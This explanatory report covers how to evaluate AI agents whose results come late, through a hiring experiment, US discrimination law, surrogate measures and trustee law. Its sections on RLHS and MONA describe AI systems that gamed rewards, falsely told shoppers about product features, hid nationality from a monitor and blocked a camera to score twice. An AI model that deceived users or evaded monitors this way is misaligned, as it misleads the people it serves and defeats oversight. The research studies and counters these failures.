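Under the Guidelines, an employer may continue to use a method without full evidence of validity if it already has substantial evidence and has a study under way that should supply the rest within a reasonable time. For an agent that changes every quarter, a sensible reading would be that the employer should test each update on stored applications and treat a major change, such as a new underlying model, as a new method. None of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei coded established that an AI system could safely make final hiring decisions by itself.

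### An experiment with AI interviewers

Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, in which AI interviews raised the chance of a job offer by 12%, also followed applicants after the offer. The researchers worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to three groups. They assigned 40,103 applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 choose. Everyone who completed an interview also had to take a test of English and analytical skills. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

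| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |
| Stayed a month, among those who started | 82.0% | 81.9% | About 0% |

The first three rows are shares of everyone assigned to each group, so random assignment makes the comparisons fair. The last row is calculated from the paper's counts and changes how to read the retention result. The AI group had more employees after a month because recruiters made more offers and a larger share of the people with offers started work. Those who started were no more likely to stay. *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's business school, Chicago Booth, reports that people who started after an AI interview were 6% more likely to stay. In the paper, the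 6% applies to people who accepted an offer, many of whom never started.

Equal retention is still good for the firm, since it made more hires without a visible fall in quality. But the margin of error on the last row is about three percentage points, and only about 15% of the people who started in the AI group were extra hires, so those extra hires could have been 20 points less likely to stay without the experiment detecting it.

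The 2026 version of Jabarian and Henkel's paper adds a result on job performance, reporting "no decline in the productivity of hired workers" in its abstract. Productivity is closer to what an employer wants to know than whether someone stayed for a month. But the result applies only to people the firm hired, and its strength depends on the smallest decline the data could have revealed.

The extra offers most likely came from Anna collecting more useful information. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the firm's 14 topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Recruiters gave AI interviews higher scores, mostly by giving medium scores instead of low ones. They also gave more weight to the language test and less to the interview when deciding on offers.

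However, recruiters judged both the interviews they held themselves and those Anna held, so using Anna also separated interviewing from judging. Some of the effect may come from that separation, which a firm could introduce without AI.

The experiment also did not test an agent that decides whom to hire. In Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job*, Jabarian said that firms cannot yet leave the more nuanced evaluation of candidates entirely to AI. The results come from entry-level jobs in an industry where, by estimates the researchers cite, up to 60% of workers leave each year. They may not apply to hiring engineers or head teachers, whose performance takes longer to judge.

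Among applicants given a choice, 78% chose the AI interviewer, and they had lower test scores on average than those who chose a human. Comparing the two kinds of interview within this group would therefore have made the AI look worse than it was, which is why the random assignment matters. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes follow-up research in which offering a choice benefited firms and highly skilled applicants but disadvantaged less experienced ones.

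PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid post as PSG's chief AI economist, which he disclosed. The results at least contradicted the firm's own recruiters. Of those surveyed, 48% predicted lower retention after AI interviews and only 13% predicted higher, so experienced recruiters' opinions would have been a poor substitute for the experiment.

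### The four-fifths rule

The Guidelines call for US employers to validate a selection method only when it has an *adverse impact*, meaning that it selects people of one race, sex or ethnic group at a substantially lower rate than another. Under the four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose an agent shortlists 60 of 200 men (30%) and 20 of 100 women (20%). The women's rate is 67% of the men's, so the agent fails the test. But if the agent treated both groups equally, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 15. With 10,000 applicants of each sex and rates of 30% and 27%, the women's rate would be 90% of the men's and the agent would pass, although the difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The test is a rough first check, and a company should look at statistical significance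 too.

A company can apply the rule on the day the agent produces its shortlist, long before anyone knows how the hires will perform. But the rule measures only who gets through, so an agent that picked names at random from a large enough group of applicants would usually pass, and a highly accurate screen could fail.

### Where the law stands

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the ban also covers *disparate impact*, where a rule that looks neutral excludes one group more than another without being related to the job. Duke Power had required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well.

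A disparate-impact case now has three steps. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

In 2026, the federal government began to withdraw the Guidelines that explain how employers can meet the second step. The main events, as reported by the National Law Review (2026), were:

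| Date | Body | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | Concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII |
| 31 July | Office of Personnel Management (OPM) | Its removal of the Guidelines from federal civil service rules took effect |
| 16 October | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Sent a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of its version to the White House's regulatory office for review |
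| 26 October | Labor Department | Its withdrawal of the version for federal contractors took effect |

The EEOC's version matters most to private employers. The agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. National Law Review's *Federal Employment Rules Scrapped, with More on the Chopping Block* (2026), a round-up dated 11 November, lists other withdrawn EEOC guidance but not the Guidelines, so the EEOC had probably not published the rule by then. The EEOC's version remains in force until the rule takes effect.

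Withdrawing the Guidelines would not repeal Title VII. Applicants can still sue, and courts may continue to find the Guidelines' principles persuasive. Some states are strengthening their own rules. New Jersey's rules on disparate impact cover automated hiring tools, and Illinois bans AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment. Even OPM (2026) kept its requirements that federal hiring methods be job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound analysis of the job.

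In the best-known lawsuit over an AI screen, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday after employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, so a software vendor may be liable as well as its customers. In 2025, she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The age claim rests on a separate statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded from its opinion.

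The EU's AI Act classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for hiring software to 2 December 2027.

### The dispute over validation duties

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the Guidelines require far more than Title VII. The Guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity, and 25 for construct validity. The Office argues that these requirements are expensive, that few employers can understand them, and that they discourage new hiring methods. Since nearly every method has some adverse impact on some group, the duty to validate applies to nearly every employer. The Office also objects on constitutional grounds that employers will avoid the expense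 by adjusting their decisions to balance the numbers by race, which is itself discrimination.

A proposed legal standard would presume that common methods such as aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job. An employer would have to show only that its method was a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and only methods with no plausible connection to the job could create liability.

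A group of former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs, published a rebuttal on 1 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, they argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination and that since 1964 it has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of employment opportunities. They say the Supreme Court has applied the rules on intentional discrimination and disparate impact together for decades, and that the Justice Department produced no evidence that the established reading pushes employers into race-based decisions. They warn that the opinion would give employers wide freedom to use AI screens that nobody has properly tested.

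The Office is right that many employers can't carry out a full study. A company that hires ten people a month and updates its agent every quarter could never finish a predictive study of any one version. But a plausible connection to the job is weak evidence that a method works, because ranking résumés looks related to almost any job whether or not the agent ranks them well.

When results are late, the outcome of a case may depend mostly on which side has the burden of proof. For at least the first year of a new screen's use, nobody knows how well it predicts performance. If the employer has to justify an adverse impact with evidence, it is exposed to lawsuits during that year. If the law presumes the screen is job-related, rejected applicants have to prove otherwise without the scores or the performance records. The Office would also reject a proposed alternative if its effectiveness were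 "reasonably debatable", as is nearly always true of a new method.

The records may also become harder to obtain. The National Law Review reports that a second EEOC proposal, not yet open for public comment, would end employers' duty under the Guidelines to keep validation documents and data on selection by race, sex and ethnicity. An employer that deleted its rejected applicants' scores could no longer measure how much hiring had narrowed the range of scores or test a new version of its agent on old applications.

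## Early measures that stand in for the late result

A company that cannot wait a year to see how its agent's hires perform will probably judge the agent on an earlier measure, such as a three-month review or whether new hires stay for 30 days. Screening programmes do the same when they count the cancers a new method detects. An early measure can replace the late result if it captures every way the decision affects that result. This condition is much stronger than correlation with the result, and it is especially hard to meet when someone trains or selects an agent on the early measure.

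### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice worked out the standard condition in 1989 for medical trials, where researchers often want to use something like tumour size in place of survival. According to *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, Prentice wanted a test of whether a treatment affects the early measure to be a valid test of whether it affects the late result too. His main requirement is called Prentice's criterion (a different thing from the "criterion" of hiring research). It requires that, for people with the same early measure, knowing which treatment they received adds nothing to a prediction of their outcome. If W is the treatment, S the early measure and Y the late result, then:

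P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S), also written W ⊥ Y | S

The early measure must also predict the late result, and any effect of the treatment on the early measure must lead to an effect on the late result.

Suppose a company reviews all new hires after three months and judges after a year whether they have succeeded. The "treatment" is having the agent choose the hires instead of recruiters. Each row below describes 100 hires:

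| | Pass the review | Success rate among those who pass | Success rate among those who fail | Succeed after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' hires | 70 | 80% | 20% | 62 |
| Agent's hires, if Prentice's criterion holds | 90 | 80% | 20% | 74 |
| Agent's hires, if the agent favours people who make a good first impression | 90 | 60% | 20% | 56 |

In the last row, hires who pass the review are still three times as likely to succeed as those who fail. The review is strongly correlated with success in both groups, and the agent's hires do better on it, but fewer of them succeed. At three months, the company could not tell the last two rows apart, because the agent's hires have the same pass rate in both.

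*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for researchers, describes his criteria as "of limited usefulness in practice". One difficulty is that checking the main requirement requires late results for both treatments, and anyone who has those no longer needs the early measure to compare the treatments.

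### The heart drugs that improved the early measure

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) exposed the best-known failure of an early measure. After a heart attack, people whose hearts often beat prematurely are more likely to die suddenly, so a drug that suppresses the premature beats seemed likely to save lives.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how researchers first gave one or more of three drugs to 2,309 heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour. A drug suppressed the irregular beats in 1,727 of them, and the researchers then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%), and the researchers stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports a final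 count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

Everyone in the comparison had already responded well to a drug by the early measure, so a doctor who checked their heart recordings would have seen a success every time. A larger study of heart recordings would only have made the drugs look more certain to work. The drugs must have harmed patients in a way that the count of premature beats did not capture. Premature beats predicted death among untreated patients, but this did not mean that every method of removing them would prevent deaths.

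### The surrogate index

A treatment can affect the late result in several ways, so one early measure will often miss some of them. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into one prediction of the late result. The method uses data from a new experiment, which has early measures but no late results yet, and an older set of records, which has both. The older records do not need to include anyone who received the new treatment.

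1. In the older records, estimate how the early measures predict the late result. The prediction is the *surrogate index*, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], where X is what people knew about each case beforehand.
2. In the new experiment, calculate the index for everyone from their early measures.
3. Subtract the average index of the control group from the average index of the treated group. The difference is the estimated effect on the late result.

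Suppose a company's old records show that each extra point on a new hire's three-month call score adds 0.4 points to their first-year performance, and each extra point on a product knowledge test adds 0.3. In a new trial, the agent's hires score five points higher than the recruiters' hires on calls but two points lower on the test. The estimated effect on first-year performance is 0.4 × 5 − 0.3 × 2, or 1.4 points. Because the weights come from the records, a manager can't choose whichever measure makes the agent look best.

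Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, one of the sites in a randomised trial, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 in the control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers tried to recover that result using only the early data from Riverside. For the older records, they used data on 13,725 people from three other sites, ignoring who had been in the programme there.

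The early measures were each person's employment, earnings and welfare payments in every quarter. A World Bank blog gives a simplified version of the first step, using six quarters of employment:

employment over nine years = a + b₁ × (employment in quarter 1) + … + b₆ × (employment in quarter 6)

The table compares the index with a simpler method that assumes the average effect so far will last all nine years. The measured effect was 6.4 points.

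| Quarters of data | Assuming the effect so far will last | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index was almost exactly right, seven and a half years before the full result was available. The simpler method's estimate was nearly twice the true effect, because Riverside encouraged people to take any job quickly and the early advantage faded. That method needed more than six years of data to come within two standard errors of the true effect. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, reports that some technology companies use a similar shortcut. They take the short-run effect on a metric, possibly multiplied by a conversion factor, as their estimate of the long-run effect on the same metric.

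According to the paper, the index was also more precise than waiting for the late result, with a 35% smaller standard error. It leaves out changes in employment that the early measures do not predict, which are mostly noise. But if the assumptions are false, the company gets a wrong estimate with a misleadingly narrow margin of error.

The test is encouraging, but the researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had all nine years of results. Someone who stopped after one quarter would have estimated a gain of 1.1 points and might have cancelled a useful programme. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library of early measures that have matched late results in several past studies. The next researcher studying job training could learn from such a library to wait six quarters, but nobody has decades of comparable studies of AI agents to build one from.

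### Assumptions an agent is likely to break

The surrogate index gives the right answer under three assumptions:

| Assumption | What it means for a hiring agent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Whether the agent or a recruiter fills a vacancy is unrelated to how the hire would turn out, given what the company knew beforehand | Managers give the agent the easy vacancies |
| Surrogacy (Prentice's criterion) | Among hires with the same early measures, those the agent chose do as well as those the recruiters chose | The agent favours people who do well only at first |
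| Comparability | Early measures predict the late result for new hires as they did in the older records | The job has changed, or the agent hires a different kind of person |

The company can ensure the first assumption by assigning vacancies at random. The other two are harder to ensure, and Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions can't be tested with the data the method uses. Testing them requires late results.

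In Riverside, the researchers had the long-term results. With six quarters of data, knowing whether someone was in the programme barely improved the prediction of long-term employment, so surrogacy looked reasonable. With three quarters or fewer, surrogacy clearly failed. Comparability failed even with six quarters, because employment in Riverside was about 1.1 points lower than the same early measures would have predicted elsewhere (t = −3.0). The estimate of the programme's effect could still be accurate, because a gap that is the same for everyone lowers both groups' averages equally and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The gap would not cancel out if it were larger for people who found work early, because the programme increased their number.

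Without these assumptions, the early data are of little use. When Athey and colleagues dropped surrogacy, the six-quarter data were consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. When they dropped comparability instead, the range ran from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4. They could not tell in either case whether the programme had helped.

A company may be able to narrow the range from outside knowledge. If the agent's hires and the recruiters' hires with the same early measures differ by at most c points in later performance, a failure of surrogacy can throw the estimate off by at most c points. In the hiring example, where the estimated gain was 1.4 points, the agent is probably better if c is 1, but the company can't tell whether the agent is better if c could be 3.

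Surrogacy is the assumption an AI agent is most likely to break. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. If all its past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were probably interested in the product, so clicks predicted sales. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people with no interest in buying, so the same prediction no longer works. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the website, should reduce the error. But an agent rewarded for clicks would have a reason to look for clickbait, and rewarding it for time on the website as well would give it a reason to look for ways to waste people's time.

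Surrogacy can also fail when an unobserved cause affects both the early measure and the late result. Suppose motivated employees both score higher on the product test and perform better later. An index based on older records then gives the test a large weight, partly because scores reflect motivation. An agent that hires people who have memorised product manuals would raise test scores without hiring more motivated people, so the index would overstate the agent's benefit. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified method for such cases.

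The company can test its index before the final results arrive by using the first month's measures to predict performance at six months. After six months, it can check the prediction separately for the agent's hires and the recruiters' hires. If the prediction is too high only for the agent's hires, the company should not trust the index for the full year. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the agent's effect could still change after six months. The company would also have to repeat the test for each new version of the agent.

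### Health costs as a measure of need

An early measure can predict well on average and still be wrong for a particular group. US health systems use algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined a widely used algorithm that predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Its designers used cost in place of illness, which is harder to measure.

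The US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Suppose it spends $1,000 a year for each chronic illness in a White patient and $800 for each one in a Black patient. A White patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five would each cost $4,000 a year, so an algorithm that predicted cost perfectly would give them the same score.

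Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* describes an algorithm that automatically identified patients for a programme of extra help if their risk score was at or above the 97th percentile. Patients between the 55th and 96th percentiles might get a place if their doctor agreed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had on average 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

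Cost was the wrong thing to predict, so predicting it more accurately would not have solved this. When the researchers changed the target to include the number of chronic illnesses a patient was likely to have in the next year, the bias fell by 84%, according to NIHCM, a health research foundation. An organisation that delegates such decisions to an agent can look for the same problem by comparing people from different groups who received the same score. The comparison requires at least some direct measurements of what the organisation cares about, which in this case were records of illness.

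### Training an agent on the early measure

Choosing between existing options by an early measure is usually better than choosing at random, even if the measure is weak. Suppose a company tests 100 versions of an agent, and the early measure has a correlation of 0.5 with the late result across versions. If both are normally distributed, the version with the best early measure will on average be 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on that measure and 1.25 above it on the late result. The early measure therefore overstates how good the chosen version is.

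The benefit can be too small to detect if the early measure is poor. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing which customers a company should target to increase its revenue over 18 months. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. A policy that instead maximised revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing approach.

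Training can cause a worse problem than this, because the agent can find behaviour that did not exist when anyone measured the correlation. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. These preferences are an early measure of whether an answer will turn out to be useful.

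Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the shopper has to ask about them. The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the shopper had made a choice and learned whether the product had that feature. The second method is *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS). A larger language model played the shoppers, simulated the consequences and gave the training ratings.

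The researchers measured the real value of the advice by what the shopper bought. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. For example, a shopper who paid $1,000 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $800 scored 0.8.

When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, those ratings rose steadily while the value of its advice fell below zero. It learned to make false claims, such as telling a shopper that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The version trained with hindsight told the shopper that none did, and both its ratings and the value of its advice rose during training.

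The researchers then tested both methods on 200 people, using chatbots built on Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. Each person rated the conversation twice, before and after learning whether the product they bought met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
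| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two chatbots on immediate ratings would have found them about equally good, but people advised by the one trained on such ratings would on average have done better to buy nothing. The immediate ratings were significantly correlated with the value of the purchase for the chatbot trained with hindsight (p = 0.0005), but not for the one trained on immediate ratings (p = 0.47). With about 100 people using each chatbot, the study could have missed a weak correlation, but this is what one would expect if training on the ratings had made them less informative. A company could therefore keep at least one early measure out of an agent's training and out of the choice between versions, and use it only to check the agent.

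An earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), found a similar effect with human evaluators. It concluded that training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade people of wrong answers. The researchers also tried rewarding a model only for correct answers to questions, or for programs that passed every test. Its work became more correct, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, its explanations were often unconvincing, so evaluators chose "unsure". Approval could therefore favour persuasive wrong answers and undervalue correct ones. The researchers could measure this because their questions and programs had known right answers, which a research plan or a hiring decision does not have.

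These experiments used models that are small or old by 2026 standards, so they show how the problem arises but not how large it would be in a current agent. A more capable agent might better understand what people want, but it might also be better at persuading them.

Hindsight simulation works well for a television because anyone can look up whether it has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation need not be perfect, because its errors do not depend on what the chatbot tells the shopper, so training does not reward the chatbot for raising false hopes. But if the simulation always overrated expensive televisions, training would still teach the chatbot to recommend them. A simulation of a new hire's first year would be largely a guess about who performs well, which is what the company was trying to find out.

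### Rewarding approved steps

Another approach is to stop rewarding the agent for outcomes that happen later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that lead to the most total reward, including reward from later steps. A MONA agent learns to choose the action a that maximises only this, where s is its current situation:

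r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what it led to. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only if the overseer thinks each step is a good idea when the agent takes it.

This is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent uses one step to make a later step score well without doing what its developers want. The researchers tested three cases:

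- **Writing code.** The agent wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on passing its own tests. Under ordinary training it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote better programs, as measured by separate tests that it had not written.
- **Assessing loans.** The agent rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow did so 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described identical finances more favourably for a Welsh teacher than for an English one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never penalised it. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality.
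- **Moving blocks.** In a simple grid world, an agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and the task ended when a camera saw it. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one block so they could score twice. The MONA agent did not.

MONA suits decisions with late results because the agent can train without waiting for them. But it conflicts with the idea behind RLHS of showing evaluators the consequences. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of the loan test in which approval depended on the decision a fixed copy of the agent then made. The agent again learned to pass on nationality through its tone, because that led to a better outcome. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer and never on what happened. Liang and colleagues' chatbot shows the danger of that rule, since its false claims seemed good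 to shoppers at the time.

MONA and hindsight protect against different kinds of error. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not help when an agent can fool the overseer in a single step, and an agent can mislead a shopper with one answer. Hindsight helps with that but gives the agent a reason to tamper with whatever measures the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues argue that for future agents with superhuman abilities, it will be safer to use foresight, as MONA does, and deal with single-step deception by other means. This is plausible when the agent can influence how people measure its results. An agent that recommends televisions has little power to change their resolution, so hindsight seems the better choice for that agent.

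The main drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer would not recognise as good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never learn to play it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and suggested better monitoring instead. They expected the trade-off to change as agents became harder to monitor and their failures more dangerous.

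Training on approval also works less well where experts predict poorly. The AI researchers in Wen and colleagues' study, for example, did no better than chance at picking the better of two ideas. An agent trained on such approval would learn to propose research that experts like, with little incentive to propose anything better. MONA can work with imperfect approval, and in the grid world the agent often behaved well even when the researchers added random errors to the overseer's estimates. Random errors partly average out over many decisions, but an agent will learn a prejudice that all its overseers share.

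## Judging the process instead of the result

MONA rewards an agent for steps that look sensible when it takes them. Courts have long applied a similar standard, called *prudent process*, to people who manage other people's money. A court judges a decision by how someone made it and what they could have known at the time, not by its result. This suits investment decisions because a court can examine the process at any time, while it may take decades of returns to tell skill from luck. But legislators wrote the standard for people and firms that can be sued, so it doesn't fit AI agents well.

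### Outcome bias

In 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, which reported five studies. Students read about medical decisions and gambles that other people had faced. The students knew they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. They still rated the thinking as worse and the decision-maker as less competent when the decision turned out badly, even though they said, when asked, that outcomes should not count.

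After a bad outcome, the students were also less willing to let someone decide for them. A client who reacted the same way would give an AI agent more money after a lucky year and less after an unlucky one.

A bad result is often only weak evidence of a bad decision. Suppose 80% of trustees invest carefully, and careful trustees lose money in 30% of years while careless ones lose money in 40%. After a loss, the chance that a trustee was careful falls only from 80% to 75%. Someone who has read a full record of the decision should change their mind even less, because they already know most of what they could learn from the loss.

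### The Uniform Prudent Investor Act

A trustee manages property for other people, called beneficiaries. In the US, the standard for trustees goes back to *Harvard College v. Amory* (1830), in which a Massachusetts court told them to invest the way prudent people manage their own affairs. Palkowski's law review article *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* explains that courts then judged each investment separately, so trustees avoided anything risky. This caution became costly when inflation rose in the 1970s, because a portfolio can keep its dollar value while losing much of its purchasing power.

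The Uniform Prudent Investor Act (1994), a model law for the states, directed courts to judge the whole portfolio instead. By 2008, 44 states and the District of Columbia had adopted versions of it. Two of its sections are the most relevant to decisions whose results come late.

Under Section 8, a trustee's compliance depends on the facts and circumstances at the time of the decision, not on hindsight. A trustee who buys a diversified stock fund a month before a crash has not broken the rule just because the fund fell. One who puts the whole trust into a friend's start-up without investigating it has probably broken it, even if the shares double.

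Section 9 lets a trustee delegate investment decisions to an agent. The trustee must use reasonable care, skill and caution in three tasks:

1. choosing the agent
2. setting the scope and terms of the delegation to fit the purposes of the trust
3. reviewing the agent's actions periodically to check that it is keeping to those terms

A trustee who does all three is not liable for the agent's decisions. In exchange, the agent owes the trust a duty to take reasonable care to follow the terms, and submits to the state's courts by accepting the work. Beneficiaries can therefore sue the agent over those decisions instead of the trustee.

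### Whether an AI can be the agent

Palkowski argues that section 9 probably allows a trustee to delegate to an AI. The Act does not define "agent", and he found no state or federal statute that bans AI from the role. Courts also look mainly at what the trustee did. In *O'Neill v. O'Neill* (2006), an Ohio court applied the three duties, and in *In re Estate of Cooper* (2005), a Pennsylvania court confirmed that trustees who fulfil them are not responsible for the agent's investment decisions. Neither court based its ruling on the agent's credentials or technology.

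In *AI and the Prudent Investor Rule*, Tracz (2026) considers a different arrangement, in which the trustee hires an agent who uses AI. He argues that because AI has serious limitations in investing, a trustee can't take reasonable care without knowing how the agent uses it. The terms of the delegation and the periodic reviews should then cover the agent's use of AI too.

The two readings leave beneficiaries in very different positions:

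| Arrangement | Trustee's position | Who owes the trust the agent's duty of care |
|---|---|---|
| An investment firm is the agent and uses AI | Protected if the trustee fulfils the three duties | The firm |
| The trustee uses AI software as a tool | Responsible for the decisions, as if no agent existed | Nobody, unless the vendor accepts the duty by contract |
| The AI itself is the agent | Protected if the trustee fulfils the three duties | Nobody who can pay |

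The third arrangement is hard to reconcile with the rest of section 9. Software can't owe a duty, appear in court or pay damages, so a careful trustee would escape liability and nobody else would be liable. Palkowski is right that the Act never says an agent must be human, but a non-human agent such as a company can still be sued. He also describes AI systems as "tools of delegated investment management" and says the trustee keeps ultimate responsibility, which fits the second arrangement better than the third.

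A trustee can avoid the problem by finding a company that accepts the agent's duty in writing. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, a legal framework for testing AI agents, reports that providers of professional software, especially for lawyers, often accept a limited role as an agent. Paying for a better consumer subscription generally does not change the provider's legal position. The framework proposes a contract between user, provider and agent that lists the agent's duties and limits, such as a spending cap.

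Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed writing such duties into law for consumer agents. He released a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced it as a bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. It covers agents that act for people on large online platforms, for example to shop, bank or book travel. According to *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), his office's summary of the draft, an agent would have to:

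- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense or causing foreseeable harm
- keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user
- get the user's specific consent before passing its authority to anyone else

No contract could waive these duties. The provider would have to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and the Federal Trade Commission could remove repeat offenders from a register of approved providers. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out that the bill does not settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. The bill also probably would not cover an AI that manages a trust's portfolio through a broker, although Warner has said separately that AI agents in financial services should owe a duty of loyalty to the people they act for. The bill will lapse if it does not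 pass before 3 January 2027, when the next Congress begins.

### An AI portfolio manager under the three duties

Suppose a trustee looks after $2 million for a disabled adult whose care costs the trust $80,000 a year. She is considering an investment firm whose AI agent chooses and trades funds. The firm accepts the legal role of agent.

**Choosing the agent.** Palkowski suggests examining the system's past performance, data, methods, risk controls and conflicts of interest. The firm shows the trustee a backtest with a return of 14% a year. She should ask how much of the test period came after the model's training cutoff, how many versions the firm tried, and how long the current model has traded live. If the firm tried 200 versions and the current one has traded for three months, the 14% is almost no evidence of skill. She might still hire the firm because it is cheap and rebalances the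 portfolio reliably, but she should record that as her reason and not claim that she found a manager who beats the market. Palkowski warns that prudent selection may be harder to show when nobody can explain how a system reaches its decisions.

The trustee decides what the money is for and how much risk the trust can bear. She then limits the agent to broad index funds, with 40–60% in stocks and no borrowing. At least $160,000, enough for two years of care, must stay in cash or short-term government bonds. The firm may not change the model without her approval. The model's instructions include the numerical limits, and the firm's software also blocks any trade that would break them.

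Each month, the trustee compares the holdings with the limits. Each quarter, she reads a sample of the agent's decisions and checks the fees. When the firm proposes a new model, she asks the firm to rerun past decisions with it and explain where the new choices differ. Palkowski says reviews should cover updates and unusual performance as well as returns, and that relying on the system without meaningful review would breach the Act.

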